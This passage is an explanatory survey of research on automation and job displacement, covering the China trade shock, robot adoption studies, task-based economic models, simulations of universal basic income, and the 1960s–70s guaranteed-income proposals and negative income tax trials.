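Chinese imports are not automation. A furniture factory that loses its customers to a Chinese rival may close altogether, taking with it jobs that no machine could do. A factory that installs robots stays open, makes furniture more cheaply and may sell more of it. The import shock was also bigger. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that it reduced the share of people in work by about one percentage point, 2.5 times the effect of robots. It therefore cannot show how many jobs automation will remove. It is a better guide to what happens afterwards, because a displaced machinist of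 50 has the same local employers to choose from whatever caused the layoff. (Federal aid for workers hurt by trade did treat the two causes differently.)

The China trade shock followed the United States' grant of permanent normal trade relations to China in 2000 and China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001 (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025, *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets*). Textile and furniture makers were among those hit hardest.

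In *Places versus people*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) then used government job records to follow both places and individual workers until 2019. The table gives their main results for places. It compares an area whose exposure to Chinese imports was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between areas) with an otherwise similar area. The first three rows are percentages of the area's working-age population in 2000, and the last is in percentage points.

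| Effect of higher exposure, compared with 2000 | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Share of working-age adults with a job | −1.4 | about −1 |

By 2019 the more exposed areas had gained jobs overall, but a smaller share of their people were working. This can happen when the population grows faster than the number of jobs. If a town goes from 70 jobs and 100 adults to 72 jobs and 105 adults, the share of adults in work falls from 70 to 68.6 percent.

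Most of the new jobs went to people who had not been working there in 2000. Many were young adults who were still in school then, and many were immigrants in their first American job. The new workers were more likely than the existing workforce to be female, Hispanic or college-educated. More than half of the new jobs were in health and education, and the growth was concentrated in relatively low-paying industries.

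For each standard deviation of exposure, the employment rate of former factory workers was almost one percentage point lower by 2010, though most of that gap had closed by 2019. More of them had moved into other local work, often in lower-paying industries. The lowest-paid third lost the most employment, while the highest-paid third had nearly caught up. Autor and colleagues found that, on average, factory workers did not fully recover their earnings.

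Factory workers in the exposed areas became less likely to take jobs elsewhere, although economists had expected people to leave places that lost their industry. This resembles the version of the Carrow example where a new warehouse hires young people.

Autor and colleagues suggest, as a possibility to investigate, that Social Security and Medicare may have paid for part of the local recovery. As factory workers retired, federal money for their pensions and health care would have come into the area and supported jobs in clinics and nursing homes. If they are right, this gives some support to the idea that a UBI would help places as well as individuals, by keeping some money circulating in local shops. But the scheme in Mankiw's example would replace only a fifth of the wages a town had lost, and it would not restore the factory pay of people who had moved to jobs in shops.

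Driverless trucks would probably do less damage to any one place than a factory closure, because drivers' homes are more spread out. Truck-stop towns are an exception. A driver in a large city would also have more employers to choose from, though Jacobson and colleagues' Philadelphia estimate suggests that this reduces the earnings loss but doesn't eliminate it.

### Where robots did not reduce total employment

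Companies that buy robots often hire more people. *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) covers 55,390 French manufacturing firms, of which 598 adopted robots between 2010 and 2015. The adopters grew, but their competitors shrank by more. According to MIT News, hours worked rose 10.9 percent at the adopters, while a 20-percentage-point increase in robot use across an industry was associated with a 3.2 percent fall in its employment. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026) reports that Spanish adopters also expanded at their competitors' expense.

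Suppose five firms employ 100 people each. One buys robots, cuts its prices and grows to 110 workers, while the other four shrink to 94 each. Employment rises by ten at the adopter but falls by 14 across the industry, so a study of the adopter and a study of the industry can reach opposite results and both be correct. Similarly, a growing driverless trucking company could announce new jobs at its terminals while drivers at other companies lose theirs.

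Germany is stronger evidence against the American results because the comparison there covers whole local economies. It had 7.6 industrial robots per thousand workers, against 1.6 in the United States, according to figures from the researchers on the German case, quoted by Equitable Growth. An early version of their work, *German Robots*, by Südekum, Dauth and colleagues, estimated that each robot eliminated two manufacturing jobs, or about 275,000 in total between 1994 and 2014. New service jobs offset all of these losses. The final version, *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, by Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), also found no net loss. *Does robotization affect job quality?* (2022) notes that European studies generally do not find the fall in employment that Acemoglu and Restrepo found in the United States.

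The two countries' results can both be right, because German firms handled the change differently. Existing factory workers in Germany became more likely to stay with their employer, often in a different occupation. In *Adjusting to Robots*, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2018) point to retraining within firms and laws that make dismissal expensive. Workers who keep their jobs also keep spending, which may be why service jobs grew in German areas with many robots and shrank in American ones.

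Protecting existing workers shifted much of the harm to young Germans, who found fewer manufacturing jobs when they started work. New service jobs kept total employment from falling, but they were not necessarily as good as the factory jobs these young people might have had. Any scheme for displaced workers would exclude these young people, just as it would exclude those who would have become truckers.

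The German approach also depends on an employer that has other work to offer. A car plant can retrain a welder to maintain robots or inspect finished cars. A large carrier could do the same for some of its drivers, but not for owner-operators.

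## Economic models of temporary and lasting displacement

Researchers can study what happened to telephone operators and factory workers, but they can't look up whether the next job losses will be temporary for the economy, because that depends on whether people or machines do the new work that appears. Economists therefore model both cases. They also use models to study UBI, since no advanced economy has ever paid everyone enough to live on. These models lead to different conclusions about UBI mainly because they use different assumptions about who pays for it and how people react to the tax.

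### Tasks, output and jobs

Everything an economy produces takes tasks, such as driving, welding and checking invoices. Companies pay people to do some of them and use machines for the rest. Let *Y* be the value of output and *s* the share of it that companies spend on tasks done by people. People then earn *sY* in total. If each worker earns a wage *w*, the number of workers is

*L* = *sY*/*w*.

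Automation lowers labor's share of income, *s*, because machines take over some tasks. It usually also raises output, *Y*, because cheaper production lets companies make and sell more. Suppose *s* falls from 0.60 to 0.54 while output rises 5 percent. At a fixed wage, employment is (0.54 ÷ 0.60) × 1.05 = 0.945 times its old level, a fall of 5.5 percent. If new tasks for people then raise *s* to 0.58, employment is 1.5 percent higher than at the start.

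The wage may fall instead of staying fixed. In the first case, everyone could keep working if pay fell by 5.5 percent, so lasting displacement can show up as low pay with little unemployment.

Machines that are only slightly cheaper than workers threaten them most. With *s* at 0.54, output would have to rise by 11 percent to keep employment steady, and a machine that saves its owner very little will not raise output that much. Driverless trucks may be an example, at least at first, since a carrier in the earlier cost example saves only $45 on a 600-mile run.

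### New tasks and rising demand

In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) call the fall in *s* the displacement effect and its recovery through new tasks the reinstatement effect. Their key assumption is that people have an advantage over machines in the new tasks. They inferred the strength of each effect in the United States from industry data, and attributed the slower growth of employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement (especially in manufacturing), weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

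*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) measures new work directly, using a database of job titles that first appeared between 1940 and 2018, linked to census records and patents. It finds that most people now work in job specialties that did not exist in 1940. Apollo's *60% of today's workers are employed in occupations that didn't exist in 1940* (2024) popularizes this finding but overstates it, because a specialty is much narrower than an occupation. A nurse trained to operate a new kind of scanner has a new specialty in an old occupation. Without the new specialties, fewer than 60 percent of workers would be unemployed, since many would be doing older kinds of work.

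According to *New Frontiers*, new work emerged in occupations where inventions made workers' output more valuable or where demand grew, and it emerged more slowly where inventions automated tasks. Over the last four decades of the data, automation reduced demand for labour more strongly than before, but the inventions that raise this demand had no greater effect. SciTechDaily reports that many of the new jobs in the first 40 years were middle-class factory and office jobs, while later ones were often highly paid professional work or low-wage service work. New tasks could therefore restore *s* without giving truckers who have no degree jobs as good as trucking.

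Employment can also recover if lower prices lead people to buy more. Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, simulated a labour market in which AI systems compete with 300 people for jobs at 25 firms. The arrival of AI added 7.2 percentage points to unemployment when a 1 percent price cut raised sales by about 1.5 percent, but only 0.3 points when the same cut raised sales by about 8 percent. AI did about a third of the work in both cases, but in the second the firms grew enough to keep the people too.

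In Fofanah's simulation, cheaper AI raised unemployment less. AI that cost 70 percent of a human wage raised it by 4.1 percentage points, while AI that cost as much as a human worker raised it by 9.2, because only cheap AI gave firms much reason to expand. The simulation assumes fixed wages and uses invented values for most quantities, so it illustrates a mechanism but cannot predict how much unemployment would rise.

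Rising demand for freight is unlikely to replace the jobs long-haul drivers lose. A 600-mile run is priced at about $1,200, so even if the carrier passed on its whole $45 saving, the price would fall by less than 4 percent. Freight on the route would have to more than triple to replace the lost driving, and a price cut that small would not raise demand nearly enough. New jobs for these drivers would have to come from other parts of the economy.

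### When machines can do the new tasks too

Displacement could be lasting if machines become good enough to do the new tasks as well. How much income people would then lose depends on whether any essential task still requires human labor.

Suppose a product takes one hour of task A and one hour of task B, and neither can substitute for the other. People do both for $50 an hour. Then a machine takes over task A for $45, and people's share of the cost falls from 100 percent to 50 ÷ 95, or 53 percent. Later the machine's price drops to $5. People's share rises to 50 ÷ 55, or 91 percent, because most of the remaining cost is for the task that only they can do. People can therefore lose many of their tasks and still earn most of the income.

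Now suppose another machine can do task B for $5 an hour. A person who wants that work cannot charge more than the machine costs. As machines get cheaper, the most a person can earn falls too, no matter how much the economy produces.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, model both cases for a whole economy. They assume that production needs both physical capital, including robots and computers, and thinking, which people or AI can supply. If people remain necessary for some essential tasks, workers' share of income eventually settles well above zero. If AI can do every essential task, workers' share falls towards zero and nearly all income goes to the owners of physical capital. Even AI software's share eventually shrinks, because software is easier to copy than the machines that run it.

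This condition requires much more than automating trucking, or even most of today's jobs. Some work may also continue to need people because customers want a person to do it, even if a machine could. But if the condition holds, creating new tasks no longer protects workers as a group, since machines would do those tasks too.

### How to tell the two apart

Both sides expect some rise in unemployment, so a rise would not settle whether displacement is temporary or lasting. A simple calculation shows what would. Let *s* be the share of work, measured by spending, that people do. Suppose that each year machines take over 4 percent of people's work, and new tasks for people add 2.4 percentage points to *s*. At *s* = 0.60 the two effects cancel out, since 4 percent of 0.60 is 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points.

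In one future, automation runs at double speed for five years and then returns to normal. In another, automation never speeds up, but machines take half of all new tasks from the start, so people gain only 1.2 points a year. In both futures, *s* falls to about 0.50, after five years in the first and ten in the second. An economist looking only at *s* at that point could not tell them apart. Seventeen years later, *s* has risen to 0.55 in the first future and fallen to 0.40 in the second, where it is still falling toward 0.30.

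It is therefore useful to measure whether people or machines do new tasks when those tasks first appear, and how long people keep doing them. If companies mostly hire people for new tasks and still employ people to do them decades later, job losses should be temporary for the economy as a whole. If machines do most new tasks from the start, the losses should last. Lists of job titles are not enough to settle this, because they leave out tasks that only machines have ever done. Researchers would also need data on what companies spend on machines for new tasks.

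Even in the first future, a driver who was 50 when the burst of automation ended would normally retire before *s* had recovered half of its loss.

### Workers who cannot borrow

Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, argue that companies can automate too fast even when displaced workers eventually recover. Their model rests on the assumptions that workers take a long time to move into new occupations and cannot borrow much against their future pay.

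Suppose a driver's pay falls from $60,000 to $30,000 for four years of retraining and casual work, then recovers to $50,000. If a bank would lend against the later income, the driver could spend perhaps $40,000 a year throughout. Without a loan, the family has to live on $30,000 during those four years, when an extra $1,000 is worth far more to them than it will be later. An owner-operator who still owes money on a truck may be in a worse position, because the loan payments continue after the hauling work ends.

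A company deciding when to automate compares costs and savings at the market interest rate, which doesn't reflect how badly a displaced driver needs money now. A tax that slows automation gives up some later output to keep wages higher in the early years, when displaced workers need the money most. Beraja and Zorzi show that, in the basic version of their model, combining such a tax with measures to influence when workers change occupation can make displaced workers better off without making anyone else worse off. The government would therefore have reason to act even if it did not care about inequality.

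Beraja and Zorzi then fitted a more detailed version to American data, including unemployment benefits and the tax system. Under the best policy in that version, automation takes 22 years to get halfway to its final level, instead of 16. The policy is a tax that starts at about 5 percent of investment in automation, rises to 7 percent over a decade and is close to zero by year 25. Workers in automated occupations gain as much welfare as they would from consuming 0.80 percent more throughout their lives. By the same measure, other current workers lose 0.19 percent and new generations lose 0.08 percent.

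Wage supplements would have to average about $20,000 per displaced worker to help as much. The UBI in Mankiw's example would provide a similar sum at roughly the right time. It would add $6,000 a year while the driver earned $30,000, or $24,000 over the four bad years, and only $2,000 a year once pay had recovered to $50,000. But everyone else earning $30,000 would get the same amount, which would cost far more than helping only displaced workers. Beraja and Zorzi also warn that the taxes needed to fund transfers could leave other workers short of money.

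### UBI in an economy that still needs workers

Jaimovich, Saporta-Eksten and colleagues (2021), in *The Macroeconomics of Automation*, first examined what happened to people who would once have done routine work. Among American men without a college degree, the share in routine jobs fell by 17 percent between 1989 and 2017. Over the same period, the share in low-paid service work rose from 11.1 to 14.3 percent, but the share outside the labour force rose more, from 15.1 to 23.1 percent, so the main alternative to a routine job was not working.

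Jaimovich and colleagues built a model in which workers without degrees have no savings and can leave the labour force if work does not pay enough. Graduates own all the companies and pay for any new policy through higher taxes on their wages. When automation became cheaper, graduates' welfare rose by 27 percent. Welfare fell by 9.4 percent for workers who stayed in routine jobs and by 4.8 percent for those who left the labour force.

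They then compared a UBI with four other policies of equal cost. The table gives the percentage change that each one caused.

| Policy | GDP | Number outside the labour force | Welfare of routine workers | Welfare of service workers | Welfare of people outside the labour force | Welfare of graduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBI | −0.24 | +0.43 | +0.32 | +0.30 | +0.80 | −0.50 |
| Larger benefits for people outside the labour force | −0.46 | +2.97 | +0.56 | +0.37 | +2.32 | −1.34 |
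| Lower taxes for workers without degrees | 0 | −0.83 | +0.46 | +0.55 | 0 | −0.36 |
| Retraining people outside the labour force for service work | +0.72 | −4.77 | −0.20 | −2.29 | +0.32 | +1.09 |
| College for the more able routine workers | +0.44 | −1.72 | +1.38 | +0.38 | +0.01 | −1.06 |

The UBI has small effects because it pays only roughly $80 a person a year at 2017 incomes, at a total cost of about 0.13 percent of GDP. Even so, GDP falls by more than the scheme costs. Graduates work less because their taxes go up, and this makes non-graduates less productive, since companies need both. A few non-graduates then leave the labour force.

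A tax cut costing the same as the UBI helps routine workers more, because none of the money goes to graduates or people outside the labour force. But it gives nothing to people who have stopped working. Retraining raises GDP the most, assuming it permanently makes trainees 14.4 percent more productive on average, an estimate from a study of federal aid for workers hurt by trade. Retraining also harms existing service workers, who have to compete with the trainees.

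Daruich and Fernández (2024), in *Universal Basic Income*, studied a payment about 150 times as large. Every adult receives $1,000 a month in 2020 dollars, on top of existing benefits, and higher taxes on wages pay for it. Their model is distinctive in assuming that parents decide how much to invest in their children's skills and how much money to give them once the children are grown, and that the tax affects both decisions.

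The results are much worse than Mankiw's example suggests, because that example holds everyone's earnings fixed. Daruich and Fernández estimate that the UBI would cut income inequality by half but shrink the economy by almost 20 percent in the long run. People work and save less when the tax rises. Companies then have less capital, so wages fall and the government collects less from taxes on capital, which forces it to raise the tax on wages again. Parents invest less in their children, who grow up to earn less and pay less tax. Average welfare falls by 6 percent for people who are adults when the UBI starts and by 22 percent for generations born long afterwards.

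Daruich and Fernández tested which assumptions drive this result by removing them one at a time.

| Version of the model | Average welfare of adults at the start (%) | Average welfare in the long run (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Main version | −6.0 | −22.3 |
| Children's skills do not respond | −5.9 | −12.6 |
| Capital and interest rates do not respond | +2.4 | −4.2 |
| Neither responds | +2.7 | −0.8 |
| People's hours respond less to pay | −2.1 | −11.7 |

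The size of the loss is therefore much less certain than its main causes. If foreign investors replaced the capital that Americans stopped saving, for example, the outcome would be closer to the third row. The result also changes if a consumption tax funds the UBI. Every generation then gains on average, though Daruich and Fernández attribute the gain to the change of tax rather than to the payment.

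The economist Gustavo Ventura, quoted by Blei, overstates the case when he says that work of this kind shows UBI to be "generically a bad idea". Daruich and Fernández themselves note that Conesa and colleagues and Luduvice found long-run gains from payments of similar size. Those two models rely on consumption taxes and leave out parents' investment in their children.

In Daruich and Fernández's model, making job loss more common slightly reduces the harm a UBI does to current adults, who have already chosen their education and have less time to build up savings. It increases the harm to later generations. But the model represents automation only as more people out of work, and it does not specify who receives the income that machines generate. It is a better guide to a UBI in an economy that still runs mostly on human labour than to one in which wages have become a minor source of income.

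### Whether UBI would slow automation

People who lose their jobs spend less, so other companies lose sales. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, argue that this leads competing companies to automate more than is good even for their own profits. Each company keeps everything it saves on wages, but its rivals bear most of the lost sales.

Suppose ten similar companies each pay workers $50,000 for a job that a machine can do for $15,000, a saving of $35,000. A laid-off worker recovers 30 percent of the lost pay through a new job or benefits, and would have spent half of the remaining $35,000 on the ten companies' products. Each layoff therefore costs the companies $17,500 in total sales, or $1,750 each. They automate the easiest jobs first, and each further job costs more to convert. Each company keeps automating until converting one more job would cost $33,250, which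 is the $35,000 saving minus its own $1,750 in lost sales. Their combined profit would be higher if they all stopped when the conversion cost reached $17,500, which is the saving minus the sales lost by all ten.

Let *g* be the saving from automating a job, *ℓ* the sales lost across all companies as a result, and *N* the number of companies. Each company automates until the cost of conversion reaches *g* − *ℓ*/*N*, but their joint profit is highest if they stop at *g* − *ℓ*. The gap between the two, *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*), is zero for a monopolist and grows with the number of companies. A promise to automate less would not work, because any company could earn more by breaking it.

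A UBI doesn't change this decision, because it raises a company's sales by the same amount however many jobs the company automates. Wage insurance, which temporarily covers part of the pay gap when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job, works differently because it replaces some of the spending lost in a layoff. The table is based on the assumption that wage insurance raises the share of pay recovered from 30 to 60 percent.

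| | No scheme | UBI | Wage insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales lost per layoff | $17,500 | $17,500 | $10,000 |
| Conversion cost at which each company stops | $33,250 | $33,250 | $34,000 |
| Conversion cost at which all ten would do best to stop | $17,500 | $17,500 | $25,000 |
| Gap | $15,750 | $15,750 | $9,000 |

Wage insurance narrows the gap even though companies automate slightly more, because each layoff does less damage. Retraining has a similar effect if it leads to better-paid work. Only a tax on each automated job, here $15,750, would close the gap completely. A tax on profits would not, because it takes the same percentage whatever the company decides, so the most profitable choice stays the same.

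In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, UBI raises living standards and cushions profits, and they caution against using their result to judge every kind of UBI. Their key assumption is that when income moves from workers to owners, much of it is no longer spent in the companies' market. In the basic version, owners spend none of their extra profit there. Allowing them to spend some of it reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

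If only trucking automated, the layoffs would reduce demand for trucking very little, because truckers spend their wages on things like housing and food, and only a little of that money ends up paying for long-haul freight. The effect would matter only if companies automated across much of the economy at once, so that the workers they laid off were a large share of the companies' customers.

### Paying for UBI when wages shrink

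A government cannot fund a large UBI by taxing wages if labour's share of income is falling towards zero. Growiec and colleagues therefore ask which payments would still work once AI can do every essential task. Their framework shows where the money would be. It leaves out how people would respond to taxes, which is central to Daruich and Fernández's results, so it cannot show how much a government could safely take.

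An equal payment to everyone does not by itself narrow the dollar gap between rich and poor. If a person on $20,000 and a person on $100,000 each receive $12,000, they are still $80,000 apart, although the richer person now has 3.5 times the poorer person's income instead of 5 times. In an economy where owners of capital receive nearly all the income, only a tax on capital can pay for a UBI that reduces inequality substantially.

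The payment also has to grow with average income. Suppose a UBI of $12,000 equals a fifth of average income, and advanced AI makes that average grow by 10 percent a year. After 20 years, $12,000 would be only 3 percent of it. Growiec and colleagues propose tying the UBI to total income from capital.

Another option is universal basic capital, which gives everyone a share of the capital itself instead of a share of the tax on it. The payments then grow automatically with the capital. The scheme would have to bar people from selling their shares, or ownership would become concentrated again. Growiec and colleagues expect either scheme to reduce inequality, but they think a tax would give owners more reason to hide their wealth or move it abroad. They assume that people stay in control of AI and that it respects their property.

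In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, Wossnig (2026) modelled the government's finances in more detail. When the simulated government promised a UBI but taxed too little to pay for it, its debt grew out of control, because interest added to the debt faster than the economy grew. Governments that taxed enough stayed solvent, and some built up investment funds. Wossnig assumes that the economy always produces as much as it can, so the model excludes the loss of customers that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe.

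The best tax in Wossnig's simulations depends on where the owners of the AI live. Their home country can tax their income and wealth, but a country that imports AI pays licence fees that become profit abroad, mostly beyond the reach of its taxes on local companies and robots. In the earlier trucking example, a carrier pays $212,500 a year in subscription fees for each driverless truck. If a British carrier paid that to an American supplier, Britain would lose the tax it used to collect on drivers' wages, and much of the new profit would arise in the United States. To fund a UBI from that profit, Britain would have to tax the fee, either when the supplier earned it in Britain or as the money left the country.

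## Guaranteed-income proposals and experiments of the 1960s and 1970s

In 1964 a group of American scientists, writers and activists warned President Lyndon Johnson that machines would soon break the link between work and income, and asked for a guaranteed income for everyone. A federal commission rejected their forecast two years later but still favoured an income floor. Congress came close to enacting one in the early 1970s. From 1968 to 1982 the government tested negative income taxes in trials with nearly 9,000 families. Most recipients kept working, though many worked less.

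### "The Triple Revolution"

The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) had 35 members, including the chemist Linus Pauling, the economists Gunnar Myrdal and Robert Heilbroner, the civil-rights organiser Bayard Rustin and the Detroit car worker James Boggs. According to Dissent's *The Triple Revolution*, the economist Robert Theobald, the science publisher Gerard Piel and W. H. Ferry of the Fund for the Republic did the main work on the committee's memorandum. The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the committee's word for the combination of computers with self-regulating machines.

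The Committee argued that people in a modern economy get most of their income from jobs, so those who lose their jobs to machines can no longer buy much. Companies then sell less and lay off more workers, even though their factories could produce plenty for everyone. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas model a similar loss of customers.

As evidence, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution pointed out that unemployment had not fallen below 5.5 percent in the 1960s. The committee thought over 8 million people actually wanted work, twice the official count. It calculated that private industry had created only 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs added between 1957 and 1962 "through its own efforts". But those years included two recessions, so weak hiring could have had causes other than machines.

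The memorandum asked the government to give every individual and family "an adequate income as a matter of right", in place of unemployment insurance and welfare. It did not specify the size of this income or estimate the program's cost. For the transition, most of the signatories also wanted public works, low-cost housing and 100,000 more teachers a year. Theobald and Boggs disagreed with these measures because they expected machines to fill most new jobs as well. Automation would cause lasting job losses across the whole economy only if that happened.

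### The Commission's answer

Congress set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress in August 1964. Its members included the economist Robert Solow, the union leader Walter Reuther and, later, Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM. The commission published its conclusions in *Technology and the American Economy* (1966).

The Commission agreed that technology was advancing faster. Output per hour had grown by 3.2 percent a year since 1947, up from 2 percent over the previous 35 years. But it thought unemployment depended on whether demand kept up. Let *g* be the yearly growth of output, *p* the growth of output per hour, *n* the growth of the labour force and *h* the rate at which average working hours shrink. Unemployment falls if

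*g* > *p* + *n* − *h*.

The Commission put *p* at about 2.8 percent for the whole economy in the late 1960s, *n* at 1.9 percent and *h* at 0.3 to 0.4 percent, so output had to grow by more than 4.3 percent a year to bring unemployment down. The Ad Hoc Committee had similarly estimated that output had to rise by $30 billion a year, or about 5 percent, just to keep unemployment steady. The two groups mainly disagreed about whether a government could keep demand growing that fast.

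A large tax cut in 1964 tested this. Unemployment was about 5.0 percent when Johnson signed the law creating the Commission and 3.8 percent when it reported, according to the Conversable Economist (2014). During 1965, unemployment fell from 7.6 to 5.9 percent among workers with eight years of schooling or less, but only from 1.5 to 1.4 percent among college graduates. The Commission compared the labour market to a queue in which employers hire the most attractive workers first and reach further back as they need more. If machines had made uneducated workers unemployable, higher demand would not have helped them so quickly. But spending on the Vietnam War also raised demand, so the recovery did not prove that a peacetime government would raise it enough.

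The Commission's members expected job losses to be temporary for the economy, but not necessarily for the workers or places affected. They noted that coal-mining employment had fallen by 46 percent in seven years, and that many people who left farming had exchanged rural poverty for an urban ghetto. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books nevertheless thought the Commission's job was to "exorcise the specter of technological unemployment".

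The Commission still wanted public jobs, partly because raising demand until employers hired everyone in the queue for work could cause inflation before the people at the back were hired. It proposed starting with 500,000 jobs in places such as hospitals, schools and parks, which would cost about $2 billion.

The income floor was mainly for families who could not earn enough to live on. Fewer than a quarter of the 35 million Americans in poverty received public assistance, and those who did could lose a dollar of aid for every dollar they earned. The Commission asked Congress to study a negative income tax as a replacement because the country could now afford to end poverty, not because work was disappearing. For displaced workers, it wanted to improve unemployment insurance, which replaced only about 35 percent of former earnings on average.

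### How the forecasts turned out

The Ad Hoc Committee warned that private employers might create no significant number of new jobs, but the number of jobs on their payrolls grew from about 49 million in 1964 to about 62 million in 1975.

The Commission came closer. It published a projection that 88.7 million people would be in work in 1975, up from 70.4 million in 1964, and the actual number was about 86 million. But the projection assumed 3 percent unemployment and the actual rate was 8.5 percent, so employment came close to the forecast only because the labour force grew more than expected.

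Automation is a poor explanation for the high unemployment of 1975. A surge of automation should have raised productivity growth, but growth had slowed since 1973. The rise in oil prices and a deep recession are better explanations. The Commission had already blamed public policy for any future gradual rise in unemployment, which makes its general claim hard to disprove.

The Ad Hoc Committee's warning about people who give up looking for work has proved more accurate. Jaimovich and colleagues found that the share of American men without a college degree who were outside the labour force rose between 1989 and 2017. The increase came much later than the Committee expected, and while total employment was growing.

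### Nixon's Family Assistance Plan

In August 1969 President Richard Nixon proposed a federal income floor for families with children. A family of four with no other income would receive $1,600 a year, plus food stamps. The family could earn $720 a year without losing any of the payment, which then fell by 50 cents for each additional dollar earned and reached zero at earnings of $3,920. The plan was neither a guaranteed income nor a UBI, because adults who could work had to register for a job or training, with exceptions that included mothers of young children.

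Nixon's Family Assistance Plan would have done little for most displaced workers. Suppose a married father of two lost a factory job that paid $8,000 a year and found one that paid $3,000. His family would have received $460 a year, or nothing if he had no children.

The House of Representatives passed the plan in April 1970 by 243 votes to 155, but the Senate Finance Committee rejected it that November. Conservatives objected to the cost and to adding millions of working families to the welfare rolls. Many liberals and welfare campaigners thought $1,600 was too little and disliked the work requirement. Senators also found that the plan could discourage work when combined with other benefits. A family would gain nothing from an extra dollar of earnings if it lost 50 cents of its payment, 25 cents of food stamps and 25 cents to higher public-housing rent.

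The House passed a revised version in June 1971 that replaced the smaller payment and food stamps with $2,400 for a family of four. The Senate would not accept it, and in October 1972 Congress dropped the family payments. It kept a federal income floor for elderly, blind or disabled people, which became Supplemental Security Income.

### The four trials

The experiments began because the Office of Economic Opportunity, the federal anti-poverty agency, could not persuade the President to propose a negative income tax. According to an account quoted in the Senate Finance Committee's *Materials Related to Welfare Research and Experimentation* (1978), the agency decided instead to fund a trial to get "hard evidence" on whether the idea would work.

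Each plan set a guarantee, the payment to a family with no earnings, and a withdrawal rate, the share of any earnings that the government deducted from that payment. The table lists the main plans as Burtless describes them in *The Work Response to a Guaranteed Income*.

| Trial | Families | Guarantee, as a percentage of the poverty line | Withdrawal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey and Pennsylvania, 1968–72 | 1,357 | 50 to 125 | 30 to 70% |
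| Rural Iowa and North Carolina, 1969–73 | 809 | 50 to 100 | 30 to 70% |
| Gary, Indiana, 1971–74 | 1,780 | 77 or 101 | 40 or 60% |
| Seattle and Denver, 1971–82 | 4,800 | 92 to 135 | 50 or 70%, or a rate that started at 70 or 80% and fell as income rose |

The New Jersey trial enrolled only couples, while the others included single mothers. Most families received payments for three years, and a quarter of those in Seattle and Denver received them for five.

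Researchers compared these families with a control group that received no payments from the trial. Giving a generous plan to a very poor family cost a great deal, so the researchers first grouped families by characteristics such as usual income, then assigned them at random within each group. A fair comparison therefore has to be between families in the same group.

Economists expected people to work less for two reasons. The payment made it easier to live on lower earnings, and the withdrawal rate reduced the gain from each hour worked. At a rate of 50 percent, a job paying $2 an hour added only $1 an hour to a family's income, before other taxes. The next table gives Burtless's summary of the changes in annual hours worked, compared with the control group.

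| Trial | Husbands | Wives | Single mothers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | −21 (−1%) | −56 (−25%) | none enrolled |
| Rural | −56 (−3%) | −178 (−28%) | no estimate given |
| Gary | −114 (−7%) | +14 (+5%) | −112 (−30%) |
| Seattle and Denver | −164 (−9%) | −128 (−18%) | −144 (−14%) |
| Weighted average | −119 (−7%) | −93 (−17%) | −133 (−17%) |

Husbands reduced their work by an average of about three full-time weeks a year. In Gary, Seattle and Denver, most of the reduction came from people spending longer out of work, and those who had jobs worked almost as many hours a week as before. Young people also worked less, but Munnell reports in *Lessons from the Income Maintenance Experiments* that extra time in school almost completely offset this.

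Even modest reductions in work were expensive for the government. In Seattle and Denver, two-parent families received about $2,700 a year more in benefits than the control group, in 1985 dollars, but earned almost $1,800 less. The payments therefore raised their incomes by only about $900, not counting the value of the time they gained.

### Were the reductions real?

Some families probably hid earnings to receive larger payments, which would make the fall in work look bigger than it was. Burtless describes checks against unemployment-insurance records, in which the fall in earnings disappeared entirely in Gary and virtually disappeared for wives in Seattle and Denver.

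Because the trials were short, participants probably cut their work less than they would have under a permanent program, since few people would give up a good job for three years of payments. In Seattle and Denver, husbands with five-year plans cut their hours by up to 13 percent, about twice the reduction among those with three-year plans.

*What Did We Learn from the North American Income Maintenance Experiments?* (Riddell and Riddell, 2025) found a more basic problem in Seattle and Gary, where families in the payment and control groups already differed before the payments began. In Seattle, the whole control group joined in December 1970, but half of the payment group joined between August and October 1971, after a collapse in aircraft manufacturing pushed local unemployment as high as 14 percent. Later differences between the groups could therefore be due to the slump rather than the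 payments.

The same problem affects a follow-up four decades later. Price and Song (2016), in *The Long-Term Effects of Cash Assistance*, found that adults who had received payments in Seattle or Denver earned an average of $1,800 a year less after the trial ended. If the Seattle groups differed from the start, the payments may not explain all of that gap.

The remaining trials suggest that a guaranteed income noticeably reduced how much people worked. In Denver, Riddell and Riddell estimate that husbands worked 10 percent fewer hours and wives 21 percent fewer. In a similar Canadian trial in Manitoba, the reductions were 8 and 26 percent. In New Jersey, wives worked 36 percent fewer hours, but this was only 86 hours a year because few of them had jobs. Husbands' hours there did not clearly change. The original New Jersey researchers had found smaller effects for wives, partly because they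 left out about half of the families.

*Welfare versus Work under a Negative Income Tax* (Riddell and Riddell, 2021) found no credible evidence that the American trials reduced single mothers' work overall. In Denver, single mothers who already had jobs worked about 10 percent fewer hours, but those who had been on welfare worked about 35 percent more. Ordinary welfare took away most of what recipients earned, so the negative income tax gave them more reason to work. The effect of a new payment therefore depends partly on which benefits it replaces.

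### The dispute over marriage

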